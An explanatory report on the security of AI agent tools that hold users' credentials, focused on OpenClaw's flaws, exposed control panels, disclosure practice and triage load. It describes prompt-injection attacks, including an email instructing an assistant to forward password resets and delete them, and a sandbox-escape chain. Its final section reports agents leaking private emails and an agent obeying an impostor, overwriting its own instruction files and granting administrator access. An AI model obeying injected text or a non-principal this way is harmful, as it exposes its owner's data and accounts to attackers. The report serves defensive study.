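# Independent developers of AI agent tools that hold users' credentials: security risks and the rules that reach them

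## What these tools can do and who builds them

An AI agent tool is software that lets an AI model take actions, such as sending mail, running commands on a computer or spending money, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. To act for someone, the tool needs that person's credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a service that a request comes from them. Large companies sell agent tools, but hobbyists and very small teams also write many of them and often give them away. A flaw in one can let a stranger take control of a user's mailbox or laptop. How agents work and how people publish software both affect who could have prevented this and whether any rule requires the tool's developer to try.

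### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by the abilities it adds to the model, which are keeping track of earlier turns, pursuing a goal through a sequence of actions, and changing its surroundings by calling other software. The program around the model gives it a list of possible actions, which developers also call tools. To use one, the model returns a request in an agreed format, and ordinary code carries it out.

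Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the manual for a kit that developers can use to build agents on the company's Claude models, divides the cycle into five steps. The program sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available actions and the conversation so far. The model returns an answer, a request for one or more actions, or both. The program runs the actions, adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer without requesting more actions, and the program passes that answer to the user. In Anthropic's example, an agent takes four passes to repair a program that fails its tests. It runs the tests, then reads two files, then edits one and tests again, and finally reports. A bigger job can take dozens of actions.

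With each pass, instructions, conversation and results accumulate in what developers call the context, the text the model works from. When the context nears its size limit, the program replaces the older parts with a summary.

### Answering one mail

A hypothetical free agent that reads and sends Gmail first needs access to the user's account. It usually gets this through OAuth, a standard for lending a program limited access to an account. Juan Cruz Martinez of Auth0, a company that sells login systems, recalls in the company's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* that people used to give outside programs their actual username and password, so whoever broke into the program had everything. With OAuth, the user logs in at Google, sees which permissions the program requests, and agrees. Google then issues the program a token that covers only those permissions.

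A scope is a named set of permissions. Google offers one for sending mail, which it classes as "sensitive", and one for reading mail, which it classes as "restricted", its strictest category. A third, also restricted, allows everything except permanent deletion, including reading, composing and sending. The hypothetical agent requests the third scope because it has to read mail and send replies.

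The user types "answer Anna's mail". The program passes this to the model, which returns a request to fetch Anna's latest message. The program attaches the token and sends the request to Gmail, which checks the token and returns the message. The program adds the full text to the context, and the model returns a second request, this time to send a reply with specified wording to a specified address. The program attaches the same token, and the reply goes out under the user's name. The model doesn't need the token in its context at any point. Gmail checks only that the token is valid, and a valid token shows which account granted access but not whose idea the message was.

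If the agent is self-hosted, meaning it runs on the user's own computer or rented server, the token is stored on that machine. OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant of this kind, keeps its data in one folder in the user's home directory. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells users to assume that anything in the folder may hold secrets, including WhatsApp credentials, OAuth tokens, the refresh tokens that renew them when they expire, and transcripts of private messages. Huang (2026) noted in *OpenClaw Threat Model* that tokens and keys were stored there in unencrypted files. Encryption would help if the laptop were stolen, but much less if an attacker took over the agent, because the agent has to be able to use the keys.

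An agent that can run commands poses a greater risk than one that can only access mail. An operating system gives a program the permissions of whoever starts it, so such an agent can do anything the user's account can do. Evie Platform's *Security*, the documentation of a small project built around OpenClaw, makes this point to its users. Developers can restrict what an agent does. Anthropic's kit, for instance, has settings that block an action or hold it until the user approves, but developers decide whether to use them. According to its security guide as of May 2026, OpenClaw ran commands on the user's machine without asking for approval unless the user tightened the settings, which the maintainers described as a deliberate choice for convenience. In this report, a tool is high-privilege when it holds credentials or system access that would let an attacker act as the user.

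### Prompt injection

Anna's message entered the context as text, next to the user's own request. A stranger could instead send an email telling the assistant to forward all password-reset messages to a certain address and then delete them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives almost exactly this example. The model may well return requests to do both, and the program will carry them out with the user's token. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model wrongly follows text placed in an email, web page or file as an instruction.

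Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an attack in which words typed into a web form run as commands to the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that no such repair exists for language models. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks some of that text as instructions and the rest as data. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider without privileges can trick it into using its own. David C advises limiting the damage in advance, so that a model processing mail from strangers has no access to privileged actions. This advice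 is hard to apply to a mail agent, because its purpose is to read strangers' mail and send replies.

Willison's "trifecta" is a rule of thumb for when prompt injection leads to stolen data. It takes access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and some way of sending data out. Take away the first and there is nothing worth stealing; without the second the attacker has no way in, and without the third the data stays where it is. The outward channel can be as slight as loading an image from a web address that has the stolen text in it. Our mail agent meets all three conditions with a single token. The rule covers theft only, though. An agent that can delete files needs just the attacker's text to do harm. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) adds lasting memory as a fourth condition, because an instruction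 that the agent stores today can take effect weeks later. (Palo Alto Networks sells security products, as Auth0 does, and both have an interest in the alarm.)

Models have become much better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the content they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and kept it out of its final answer to the user. About 8,600 attempts (3 percent) succeeded, with rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.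 In July 2026, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the security firm behind the competition, attackers still succeeded 2 percent of the time after 15 attempts.

It is less clear how far this protects users of a hobbyist's tool. Anthropic's claim of near-immunity concerns Opus 5 inside Anthropic's own software. Users of a self-hosted agent often pick the model themselves, and may pick a cheap one. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns against using smaller or older models with an inbox open to strangers. It also cites success rates above 80 percent against leading defences once a human attacker adapts to them. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can try many times. If each malicious email had an independent 0.5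 percent chance of success, 200 of them would give the attacker a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but a low success rate per attempt is still less reassuring than it looks.

Add-ons bring in more text and more code. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a task. An MCP server is a connector that gives an agent access to a service or data source through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. People publish thousands of both. Huang found that skills in OpenClaw ran with all of the agent's own permissions, and Auth0 raised the same problem with keys, noting that a skill for checking the calendar could read the token for the user's code repositories. The risk with MCP servers tends to come from combining them. A user who installs one connector that reads private files,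 another that fetches web pages and a third that posts messages has assembled Willison's combination, even though none of the three developers built it. Chu points out that a malicious connector can also hide instructions in the description of its actions, which goes into the agent's context like everything else.

### Who builds them

An independent developer is a person or small team, paid or unpaid, without dedicated security staff. One such person can build a working agent in days because most of the parts already exist. Model companies rent out their models to anyone with an account key and a means of payment. The loop comes ready-made in kits like Anthropic's or in free libraries, and even OpenClaw took its loop from an existing library, according to the blog post *How OpenClaw Works #3*. Google publishes instructions for connecting to Gmail. The developer still needs code to join these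 parts, but a coding agent can write and test much of it. Users need little to run the finished agent. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists a piece of free software, a model key, a phone with WhatsApp, a machine that stays on and some comfort with typed commands. Google has a verification process for apps that ask for its restricted scopes, but nothing else described here requires a second person to look at the code.

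An agent tool can have great power over its users' affairs even if it has few users, and having many users doesn't mean that anyone is guarding it. The scope and the operating system fix the tool's privileges from the first day, so a mail agent with one user has the same access to that user's mailbox as an agent with a million users has to each of theirs. Users can also arrive before anyone has planned for them. OpenClaw gathered over 85,000 stars, the bookmarks of the code-hosting site GitHub, in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks. Developers need money or an employer to get security staff, and a free download brings neither. Most agent tools never get as much attention as OpenClaw. They have few users each, which gives attackers less to gain but also means that fewer people might find the flaws first.

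When users host a tool themselves, the developer holds none of their credentials, so there is no central store to steal. But the developer often does not know who is running the software or which version they have, and cannot fix it for them.

### Licences, advisories and disclosure

An open-source licence gives anyone standing permission to use, change and pass on the published code it covers. The widely used MIT licence allows sale and requires only that copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. Others, such as the GNU General Public License, also require anyone who distributes a changed version to offer its source code on the same terms. People who build on the code don't have to tell the developer, so the developer has no list of them. These licences also supply the software "as is", without any warranty, though this disclaimer protects the developer only as far as the law allows.

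A security advisory is a vulnerability report filed privately with a project. If the maintainers confirm the vulnerability, they publish the advisory so that users can see what was wrong and which release fixes it. One OpenClaw advisory, listed in GitLab's public database, concerns the assistant's Mac app. The app put the password and token for the whole system into the web address of its control page, and the browser then kept the token in storage that scripts on the page could read. The entry links to the code change that fixed this and to the March 2026 release that included it.

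A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for a confirmed vulnerability, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. The American non-profit MITRE started the CVE catalogue in 1999 so that everyone could refer to the same flaw by the same name. Scanning programs use the identifiers to warn people who run an affected version. A CVE does not prove that anyone has exploited the flaw, and a project may have many CVEs simply because more people have looked for flaws in it.

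Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer about a flaw in private and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay. A common delay is ninety days, which was made familiar by Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in other people's software. The delay gives the developer time to repair the software before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline discourages them from putting off the repair. The process depends on a developer who reads the report, can reproduce the problem and has time to fix it. It also depends on agreement about what counts as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's maintainers usually close reports that show a successful prompt injection but no way around an access control or other barrier, because they designed the software on the assumption that attackers can manipulate the model. A user could therefore lose mail to an attack that never gets an advisory.

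### The invented mail agent in three stages

How the law applies often depends on who supplies a piece of software and whether they do so as a business, so this report describes the invented mail agent and its developer in stages. At stage A, one person living in the European Union publishes the agent free of charge under an open-source licence and earns nothing from it. It has 3,000 users, who each run it on their own machine, where their Gmail token stays.

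At stage B, the developer has founded a company that sells a paid edition alongside the free one. At stage C, an unrelated company builds the free code into its own product, as the licence permits. A flaw that lets an email make the agent forward password resets to a stranger, for example, could be in the same lines of code at all three stages.

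## OpenClaw: a weekend project with access to everything

Peter Steinberger wrote the first version of OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025, on his Mac in Vienna. He was annoyed that no such assistant existed and "prompted it into existence", according to *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation*, a post on OpenClaw's own site. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that by 26 August 2026 the project had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (copies that other people make to change the code), and calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. For much of that time, Steinberger published every release alone.

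### Four names and a foundation

*Agents Unleashed*, an article on the craze, lists three earlier names for OpenClaw: WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot. Rekt News, a cryptocurrency site, attributes the first name change after the project went viral to a trademark notice from Anthropic, presumably because "Clawdbot" sounds like "Claude". During the switch, swindlers seized Steinberger's old account names in about ten seconds and drove up the value of a fake digital coin to $16 million. The project has been called OpenClaw since 29 January 2026.

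The surge had begun by then, after a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The project had 85,000 stars in the first week and soon had more than 150,000, according to CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*. By mid-February it had 200,000 stars and 3,400 pull requests (proposed code changes) awaiting a decision. Stars measure interest rather than use, and nobody has a reliable count of users.

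In mid-February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would transfer the project to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026). The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, launched in July and has committed to keeping the code under the MIT licence. Its ten employees, six of them engineers, are the project's first full-time staff. The foundation's independence is limited because Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while leading a team inside OpenAI, which is also one of its major donors.

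Version 2.0 came out at the end of August. It included more than 16,000 pull requests from 933 developers, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). Before that, the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, nearly one every two days, which is too fast for most users to keep up or for most reviewers to read everything.

Steinberger was open about the danger. A copy of OpenClaw's security page from 15 January, before the surge, describes running an agent with command access as "spicy" and warns that no setup is perfectly secure. Serious flaws became known within weeks.

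### The one-click takeover

A user can control OpenClaw from a page in the browser, and the agent uses a token to check that commands come from its owner. The flaw CVE-2026-25253 allowed an attacker to create a link that stole this token as soon as the user clicked it. The attacker then had full control of the agent and access to whatever it could reach. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of security flaws.

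Setting the agent to accept connections only from its own machine, which programmers call binding to localhost, did not prevent the attack. The user's browser runs on that machine too, so clicking the link started the attack from inside. The underlying mistake was letting a stranger's link influence a page that held the key to the whole system.

Unlike prompt injection, this was a conventional web flaw, so the maintainers could fix it, and they did in a release on 29 January. The same release fixed two other serious flaws, one in the Mac app and one in the container meant to confine the agent's commands. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* concludes from the three flaws that agents inherit old kinds of vulnerability and make them more damaging. SecurityScorecard sells security monitoring, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the January flaws do fit it.

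### Control panels open to the internet

The second problem, which did not require a click, was that thousands of people had put their control panels where anyone on the internet could find them. SecurityScorecard's research team began counting them in early February. It first searched for web pages with OpenClaw's title and found 24,034. It then searched for the small claw icon that a browser shows beside the page's name, and the count reached 40,214 within a day. Of these, 23,505 displayed an active control panel.

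Totals published since then vary widely, mostly because people counted different things on different days. The lowest, 28,663, is the number of network addresses running the 40,214 copies of the program reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Some higher totals come from a live SecurityScorecard dashboard that refreshes every 15 minutes, according to Penligent's *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy*. Others come from Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026), which used two search engines for internet-connected machines.

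| Figure | When | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 28,663 | 9 February | Network addresses in SecurityScorecard's first published count |
| 40,214 | Same count | Copies of the program at those addresses |
| 42,900 | Soon after | Network addresses, after SecurityScorecard updated its page |
| More than 135,000 | Later | Copies on the live dashboard, as The Register reported |
| More than 220,000 | Later still | The same dashboard, as HackMag reported |
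| About 65,000 | May | Public servers found through Shodan |
| About 180,000 | May | Public servers found through ZoomEye |

The May figures differ almost threefold, so none of these numbers deserves much trust beyond its order of magnitude. SecurityScorecard's page also gives a total of 4,574 addresses traced to a hosting company, but its counts for individual companies add up to more than 7,000. A matching icon shows only that a panel responded, and some panels may have required a password.

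SecurityScorecard judged 15,200 of the 42,900 to be open to complete takeover. Its better evidence is that 78 percent of the active panels were still headed "Clawdbot" or "Moltbot". The maintainers introduced the name OpenClaw on the day they released the January fixes, so panels with the older names almost certainly lacked those fixes.

An intruder would get whatever the agent had, such as saved passwords and keys, private files and the ability to message the owner's friends on WhatsApp. The number of intrusions is much less clear. SecurityScorecard linked thousands of installations to "prior breach activity", meaning that the organisation hosting the machine appears in records of earlier breaches. Many of those breaches probably had nothing to do with OpenClaw.

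Accounts differ on why so many panels were open. SecurityScorecard blames the default settings, saying that a fresh installation accepted connections from every network, including the public internet. According to OpenClaw's documentation as of November 2026, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine, unless it uses a container image. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs, and people often use one to install software on a rented server. Most of the exposed panels were on rented servers, so both accounts may be partly right, but the November documentation does not show what the default was in January.

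Another, less obvious route in was through a reverse proxy, a program that people often put in front of server software to pass on requests from outside. The forwarded requests can look as if they came from the same machine as OpenClaw, which trusts local requests. OpenClaw's security guide of May 2026 describes a check that prevents this and tells users how to configure the proxy correctly. Someone following a video tutorial could easily miss those instructions, and SecurityScorecard's dashboard has a category for tutorials that spread unsafe settings.

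In *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, SecurityScorecard's head of threat research, reported that OpenClaw's exposure rose after the first scan because new users arrived faster than existing ones secured their machines. Exposure normally falls after a first scan, as owners apply patches.

### Four flaws in a chain

Cyera, a data security company, told the maintainers about four more flaws in April 2026. The maintainers released fixes on 23 April, in version 2026.4.22 according to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*, and Cyera published its findings on 15 May. Coordinated disclosure worked as intended, giving users about three weeks to update before the flaws became public.

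An attacker first needed a foothold inside OpenClaw's sandbox, a walled-off area where the agent can run commands without touching the rest of the computer. A malicious add-on could provide one, and so could a successful prompt injection. From there the flaws did different jobs:

- Two of them let the attacker read and write files outside the sandbox. OpenClaw checked that a file was in a permitted place and opened it a moment later, and in between the attacker could swap in a pointer to somewhere else. The one that allowed writing scored 9.6, the highest of the four, because it let an attacker plant a back door.
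- Another exposed keys and tokens. OpenClaw inspected each command before running it, but the program that then ran the command interpreted it slightly differently, so a command that looked harmless could return secrets.
- The last one made the attacker the owner. A program already running on the machine could declare that it acted for the owner, and OpenClaw accepted the declaration without comparing it with the login.

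In each case OpenClaw had a safeguard, but it checked one thing and then acted on another. Cyera argues that conventional monitoring would have trouble detecting such an attack because every step resembles the agent's normal work.

The sandbox is off by default, so its flaws affected only users who had turned it on. Everyone else ran the agent without it, and a successful prompt injection could reach their files directly.

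### Where the credentials were

The May guide lists where OpenClaw keeps each credential. The WhatsApp login has its own file, the AI model keys are in another, and the tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack can be stored in the general settings. These are the unencrypted files that Huang described.

The maintainers then added credential references, which let the settings file contain only a pointer to the secret. OpenClaw fetches the secret into memory when it starts. This keeps keys out of the files that users most often share by mistake. SecurityScorecard had found people publishing their OpenClaw settings, including keys, on GitHub, where a deleted key remains visible in the project's history.

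References are optional, however, and OpenClaw's *Secrets management* confirms that plain text still works. References also do little if an old copy of the key remains, because an agent that can read files can read that copy, as OpenClaw's documentation acknowledges. Users who switch therefore have to clear the old keys from several places and run a check afterwards. Saved conversations can also include passwords that the user pasted in. The project advises users to encrypt the whole disk and give the agent its own account on the computer, which is sound advice but a lot of work for someone who only wants help with a simple task such as managing a calendar.

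Version 2.0 improved on this. TechSpot reports that OpenClaw now masks its requests for credentials to keep secrets out of the chat and the model's context, and that it can fetch secrets from the password manager 1Password. A user's approval of an automated task expires if the task changes what it does. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the installer now stops before putting an agent on a network without any login, which addresses the most basic form of the February problem.

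The same installer searches the computer for the user's existing AI accounts, such as a ChatGPT or Claude login, and offers to use them. This makes OpenClaw easier to set up, even without much thought. Sandboxing is still off by default. To start faster, the new version also stores part of the conversation unencrypted in the browser's files. It lets several people share one agent, with controls that its developers say are not a security boundary.

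InfoQ reports that some users who upgraded lost automations or could not get the agent to start. This is also a security risk, because people who expect an update to break things will put off the next one.

### The case for convenient defaults

The maintainers know that they could have made most of these choices differently. In GitHub's interview, Steinberger calls balancing convenience with a safe enough default "a hard game". Users complained when the team tightened the limits on which folders an agent could use, but looser limits risked an incident.

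He makes a fuller case in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's site. He writes that OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent. Someone who runs it alone on a Mac Mini at home doesn't face the threats that arise when colleagues or strangers share an agent. The team still aimed most of the hardening at those threats because companies had begun to rely on the software, and this took features away from people who had been fine without the hardening. The assumption of one trusted user is also why the agent can run commands without approval. This argument has some merit, since an agent that needs approval for every command can do little while its owner is asleep.

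But the argument depends on the owner understanding what the agent can do. The foundation is proud that many of its users had never written a line of code, and Vincent Koc, its chief architect, says that a good proportion of the first-time contributors whose changes it accepted are not developers. These people are the least likely to change a setting. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw's security problems were too technical for most average users to fully understand, even though the project had written pages about them. SecurityScorecard found that a significant share of the exposed installations ran on default settings, so their owners were relying on the security choices built into those defaults.

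The security researcher O'Reilly told 404 Media in January that there will always be a trade-off between capability and risk, but asked for better permissions and sandboxing to contain break-ins. Some security settings limit an agent's capability much more than others. A login on a networked agent keeps strangers out and only requires the user to enter a password, so it is hard to see why this requirement had to wait until August. Sandboxing is a harder decision because it can block the files and programs that people installed the agent to use.

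### The audit of September 2026

In September the foundation reported on an audit by Trail of Bits, a security company. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the foundation's post, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, none of them critical. Two were high in severity, 16 medium and 6 low. Trail of Bits used OpenAI's coding tools to look for flaws, and its staff then reviewed the findings. The maintainers fixed everything that needed action, both in version 2.0 and in an older version they still patch for people who don't want to upgrade.

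Several of the causes recurred. Sometimes a restriction on the first step of an agent's job did not carry over to a later step. OpenClaw also had more than one internal name for the same thing, so a rule that used one name could miss another. In other cases the program checked one resource and then acted on a different one. This mistake caused Cyera's four flaws and was still turning up months after the April fixes.

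The remaining cause is that an agent can work on a job for hours. A request to an ordinary website is over in a second, so checking permissions once at the start is usually enough. But if the owner withdraws someone's access during an agent's job, the job may continue with the old permissions. Trail of Bits concluded that OpenClaw should keep checking permissions while a job runs.

The absence of critical findings is encouraging after the vulnerability rated 9.6 in April, but the two teams examined different parts of the code, so their results don't establish a trend. The audit also provides little information about prompt injection.

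### Who helped, and why

Trail of Bits did this work under Patch the Planet, a programme launched in June 2026 that OpenAI funds in part by providing its models. Security engineers use AI to search open-source projects for flaws, then check the results themselves before reporting them to the maintainers with patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed fixes across 19 projects in the first week. OpenAI says each engagement begins with a conversation with the maintainer.

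OpenClaw had plenty of other help by then:

| Helper | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use of its models, a tool that finds and fixes security flaws, and money for the foundation |
| NVIDIA | Engineering time, advice on security, and software for running OpenClaw in a sandbox |
| Microsoft and GitHub | Support through the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund; Microsoft also contributes code |
| Tencent | Full-time maintainers for security, stability and the store for skills, and a direct line to its own security team |
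| Red Hat | A dedicated team that includes one of the core maintainers |

The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund gives maintainers security training, expert advice and money. OpenClaw took part in its fourth session, with about 50 projects. The maintainers valued meeting others with the same problems, and one of them, Josh Lehman, said he had learned what to ask his AI agents to check.

Most of these companies have a stake in the result. Microsoft announced an assistant called Scout that runs on OpenClaw's code, and NVIDIA packages OpenClaw with its own models. Steinberger says openly that the companies now helping to secure the software are the ones that use it.

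### Whether openness made it safer

Steinberger writes that critics had called OpenClaw insecure because anyone could study the code, but that "being open is why we got safer quickly". The record partly supports him. Outsiders found many of the flaws and often supplied the fixes, which would have been harder with a closed product. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, describes how the security company AISLE, using an AI system, took a couple of weeks to find and fix 15 of the 73 vulnerabilities the project had disclosed by mid-February. Koc, now the chief architect, first got Steinberger's attention by working on security.

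The timing suggests, however, that openness alone was not enough to attract scrutiny. OpenClaw had been out since November, but security companies only began examining it when it became popular in late January and February. Even then, Fort wrote, very few of the people studying the project were auditing it, although millions were running it. Steinberger says the attention came because a CVE against OpenClaw had become "a career trophy". That incentive also brought a flood of worthless reports.

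Security researchers get no recognition for finding flaws in a tool with 300 users. AISLE's headline says it is the top source of OpenClaw disclosures, and the same claim about an unknown mail agent would have no promotional value. Large companies have no reason to lend engineers to such a tool, because none of their products depend on it. Patch the Planet concentrates on critical open-source projects, which leaves out most little-used tools. Their code may be just as public as OpenClaw's but read only by the developer who wrote it.

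Some of the help could still reach a small developer. Any maintainer of an open-source project can apply to GitHub's fund, but it takes only about 50 projects at a time, and there are many thousands of agent tools. AI has made it much cheaper to search code for flaws, and a small tool has less code to search. One maintainer quoted in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* said that Patch the Planet found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in code that had been professionally audited the year before. The same maintainer had already received countless AI-written reports from other people and rated all of them below Patch the Planet's. Patch the Planet added a stronger model and a specialist who knew which results were real, but a developer working alone on a free mail agent would have to do the specialist's job.

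## Security reports to small teams: OpenClaw and Cline

By the spring of 2026, sorting real vulnerability reports from false ones had become a daily job for OpenClaw's maintainers. Steinberger writes on OpenClaw's site that GitHub listed 1,309 advisories for the project between 10 January and 30 April, about 12 a day. The maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, and the other 28 were presumably still open. That winter, staff at Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, left an accurate report unanswered for more than five weeks, and in the meantime someone apparently stole the credentials the company uses to publish its software.

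### Twelve reports a day

A security advisory used to interrupt all other work. Steinberger describes reproducing the problem, inspecting the code, fixing it, telling users and shipping a release. This was annoying when it happened five times a year, but became unworkable at fifteen times a day. Many of the false reports described OpenClaw working as intended. The senders reported that the agent runs commands, that add-ons execute code, or that someone who already has the owner's token can misuse it.

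Critical reports were less reliable than the rest. Of the 109 that GitHub listed as critical, the maintainers published 14 (13 percent) and closed 95. They published 43 percent of the others. The real gap may be smaller, because maintainers can change a report's severity, and a real flaw reported as "critical" but published as "high" would no longer be among the 109. Maintainers still can't safely skip critical reports, since about one in eight is real.

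The published advisories average almost five confirmed flaws a day over nearly four months, and Trail of Bits found more in September. A small team would have struggled to handle that many even if it had received no false reports.

The volume of advisories also strained the system that warns users. Socket, a software security company, describes a request from VulnCheck, another security company, to handle OpenClaw advisories as a batch. The request cited more than 200 advisories from about three weeks and listed 170 that had no CVE identifier yet. Scanning programs that rely on those identifiers could miss the flaws. VulnCheck had already contacted two OpenClaw maintainers. One did not respond, and the other replied that GitHub's advisories were fine for the time being. MITRE objected that the procedure was for individual vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck conceded that a mass request was probably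 the wrong format.

### How curl lost its bug bounty

Steinberger attributes part of the flood to AI-written reports and cites curl as a precedent. Curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and works on it full time, describes what happened there in *The pressure* (2026) and earlier posts on the same blog. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which pays people for finding vulnerabilities. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000 in rewards. For years, more than 15 percent of the reports turned out to be real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 percent.

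A language model can write a long report, with real function names and a plausible attack, in about a minute. The sender doesn't have to understand the code or try the attack, but the maintainer has to do both before rejecting the report. Because sending a report takes so little effort, a reward makes it worth sending many even if almost all of them fail. Stenberg suspected that bounties explained much of curl's trouble, but they can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid them, such as Ruby and Node, saw no comparable rise.

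The curl team stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and the junk went away, but reports kept coming. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) described about twice as many reports as in 2025, almost all written with some help from AI. Of these, 15 to 16 percent were now confirmed vulnerabilities, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Stenberg asked other projects whether they saw the same trend, and more than two dozen confirmed it, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel.

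A good report takes longer to handle than a bad one. Someone has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, explain it in an advisory and correspond with the person who found it. By May, curl was getting a little more than one report a day, and this work took up almost all of Stenberg's working days. OpenClaw was getting twelve a day. Even if sorting each one took only half an hour, that would take six hours before anyone had fixed anything.

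The curl maintainers eventually stopped handling vulnerability reports for the month of July, as they had announced in Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026). They did so even though curl assigns its own CVE identifiers, and the rules for organisations that do this require a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. According to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026), nothing came up that needed an identifier, and the maintainers returned to work they had neglected. They had feared a surge in reports when they reopened, but Stenberg's weekly report of 8 August 2026 lists only seven in the first week, of which they confirmed one, a low-severity flaw.

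Stenberg acknowledged that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained from the break. The break was also less risky for curl than it would be for most agent tools. Every flaw found in curl in the last few years was of low or medium severity, whereas Cyera's April findings in OpenClaw included a critical one.

### What OpenClaw counts as a vulnerability

OpenClaw had no bug bounty, and an early copy of its security policy describes the project as a "labor of love" with no budget for paid reports. The maintainers wrote down which reports they would accept in SECURITY.md, a file kept with the code. Steinberger calls it a triage tool that gives them something concrete to point to when closing a bad report.

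One version of the form asks senders to identify the exact lines of code and the release they tested, provide a demonstration that works on the current release, and explain which of OpenClaw's documented boundaries the attack crosses. This moves some of the checking back to the sender. A model can fill in the form too, but a demonstration that doesn't run is much quicker to reject than a theoretical argument.

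The boundaries follow from the assumption of one trusted person per agent. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, in a copy from September 2026, extends this to a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message the agent shares its powers, and anyone who can edit its settings counts as a trusted operator. The maintainers reject reports that one member of a shared installation can read another's conversations, because they never promised to isolate members from each other. They also reject complaints that the agent runs commands without asking. A copy of the policy from March excludes exposure to the public internet and any use that OpenClaw's documentation advises against.

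OpenClaw's maintainers do not count prompt injection by itself as a vulnerability, but they do count a gap in a barrier that should hold against a manipulated model. OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, describes one such gap. OpenClaw used a list of forbidden changes to block an agent from altering settings that only its owner should control, but the list was incomplete. The maintainers rated the flaw high severity because they do not treat the model as trusted, and they replaced the list with a short list of permitted changes. If an owner lets the agent send email without approval, a message that tricks the agent into forwarding mail crosses no such barrier.

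Critics can object that this lets the project define real dangers out of scope. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) concerns cases in which the user asks for something harmless, such as a search of their email, while an attacker controls what the agent reads. Trusting the owner does not protect against these attacks. The trust model advises users to limit the damage a manipulated model can do, but the main limits are off by default. The exclusion of discouraged uses is even broader, because the maintainers write the documentation and could in principle put a danger out of scope by adding a warning about it.

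They have a good reason for leaving out plain prompt injection. No release of OpenClaw can fix it, and hundreds of advisories without a remedy would bury the ones that users can act on. The scope makes sense for sorting reports, but the number of reports that fall within it is a poor measure of safety.

### Agents of Chaos

Much of the best-known experiment on OpenClaw falls outside that scope. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Each ran on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the researchers' personal files. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make the agents misbehave.

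Conversation alone was often enough to get the agents to disclose private data or give up control. One researcher, who did not own the agent Ash, invented a deadline and got it to hand over a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number in an email but disclosed it when asked for the whole message. Someone else changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner and opened a new channel. Ash accepted the false identity, overwrote its own instruction files and gave the impostor administrator access.

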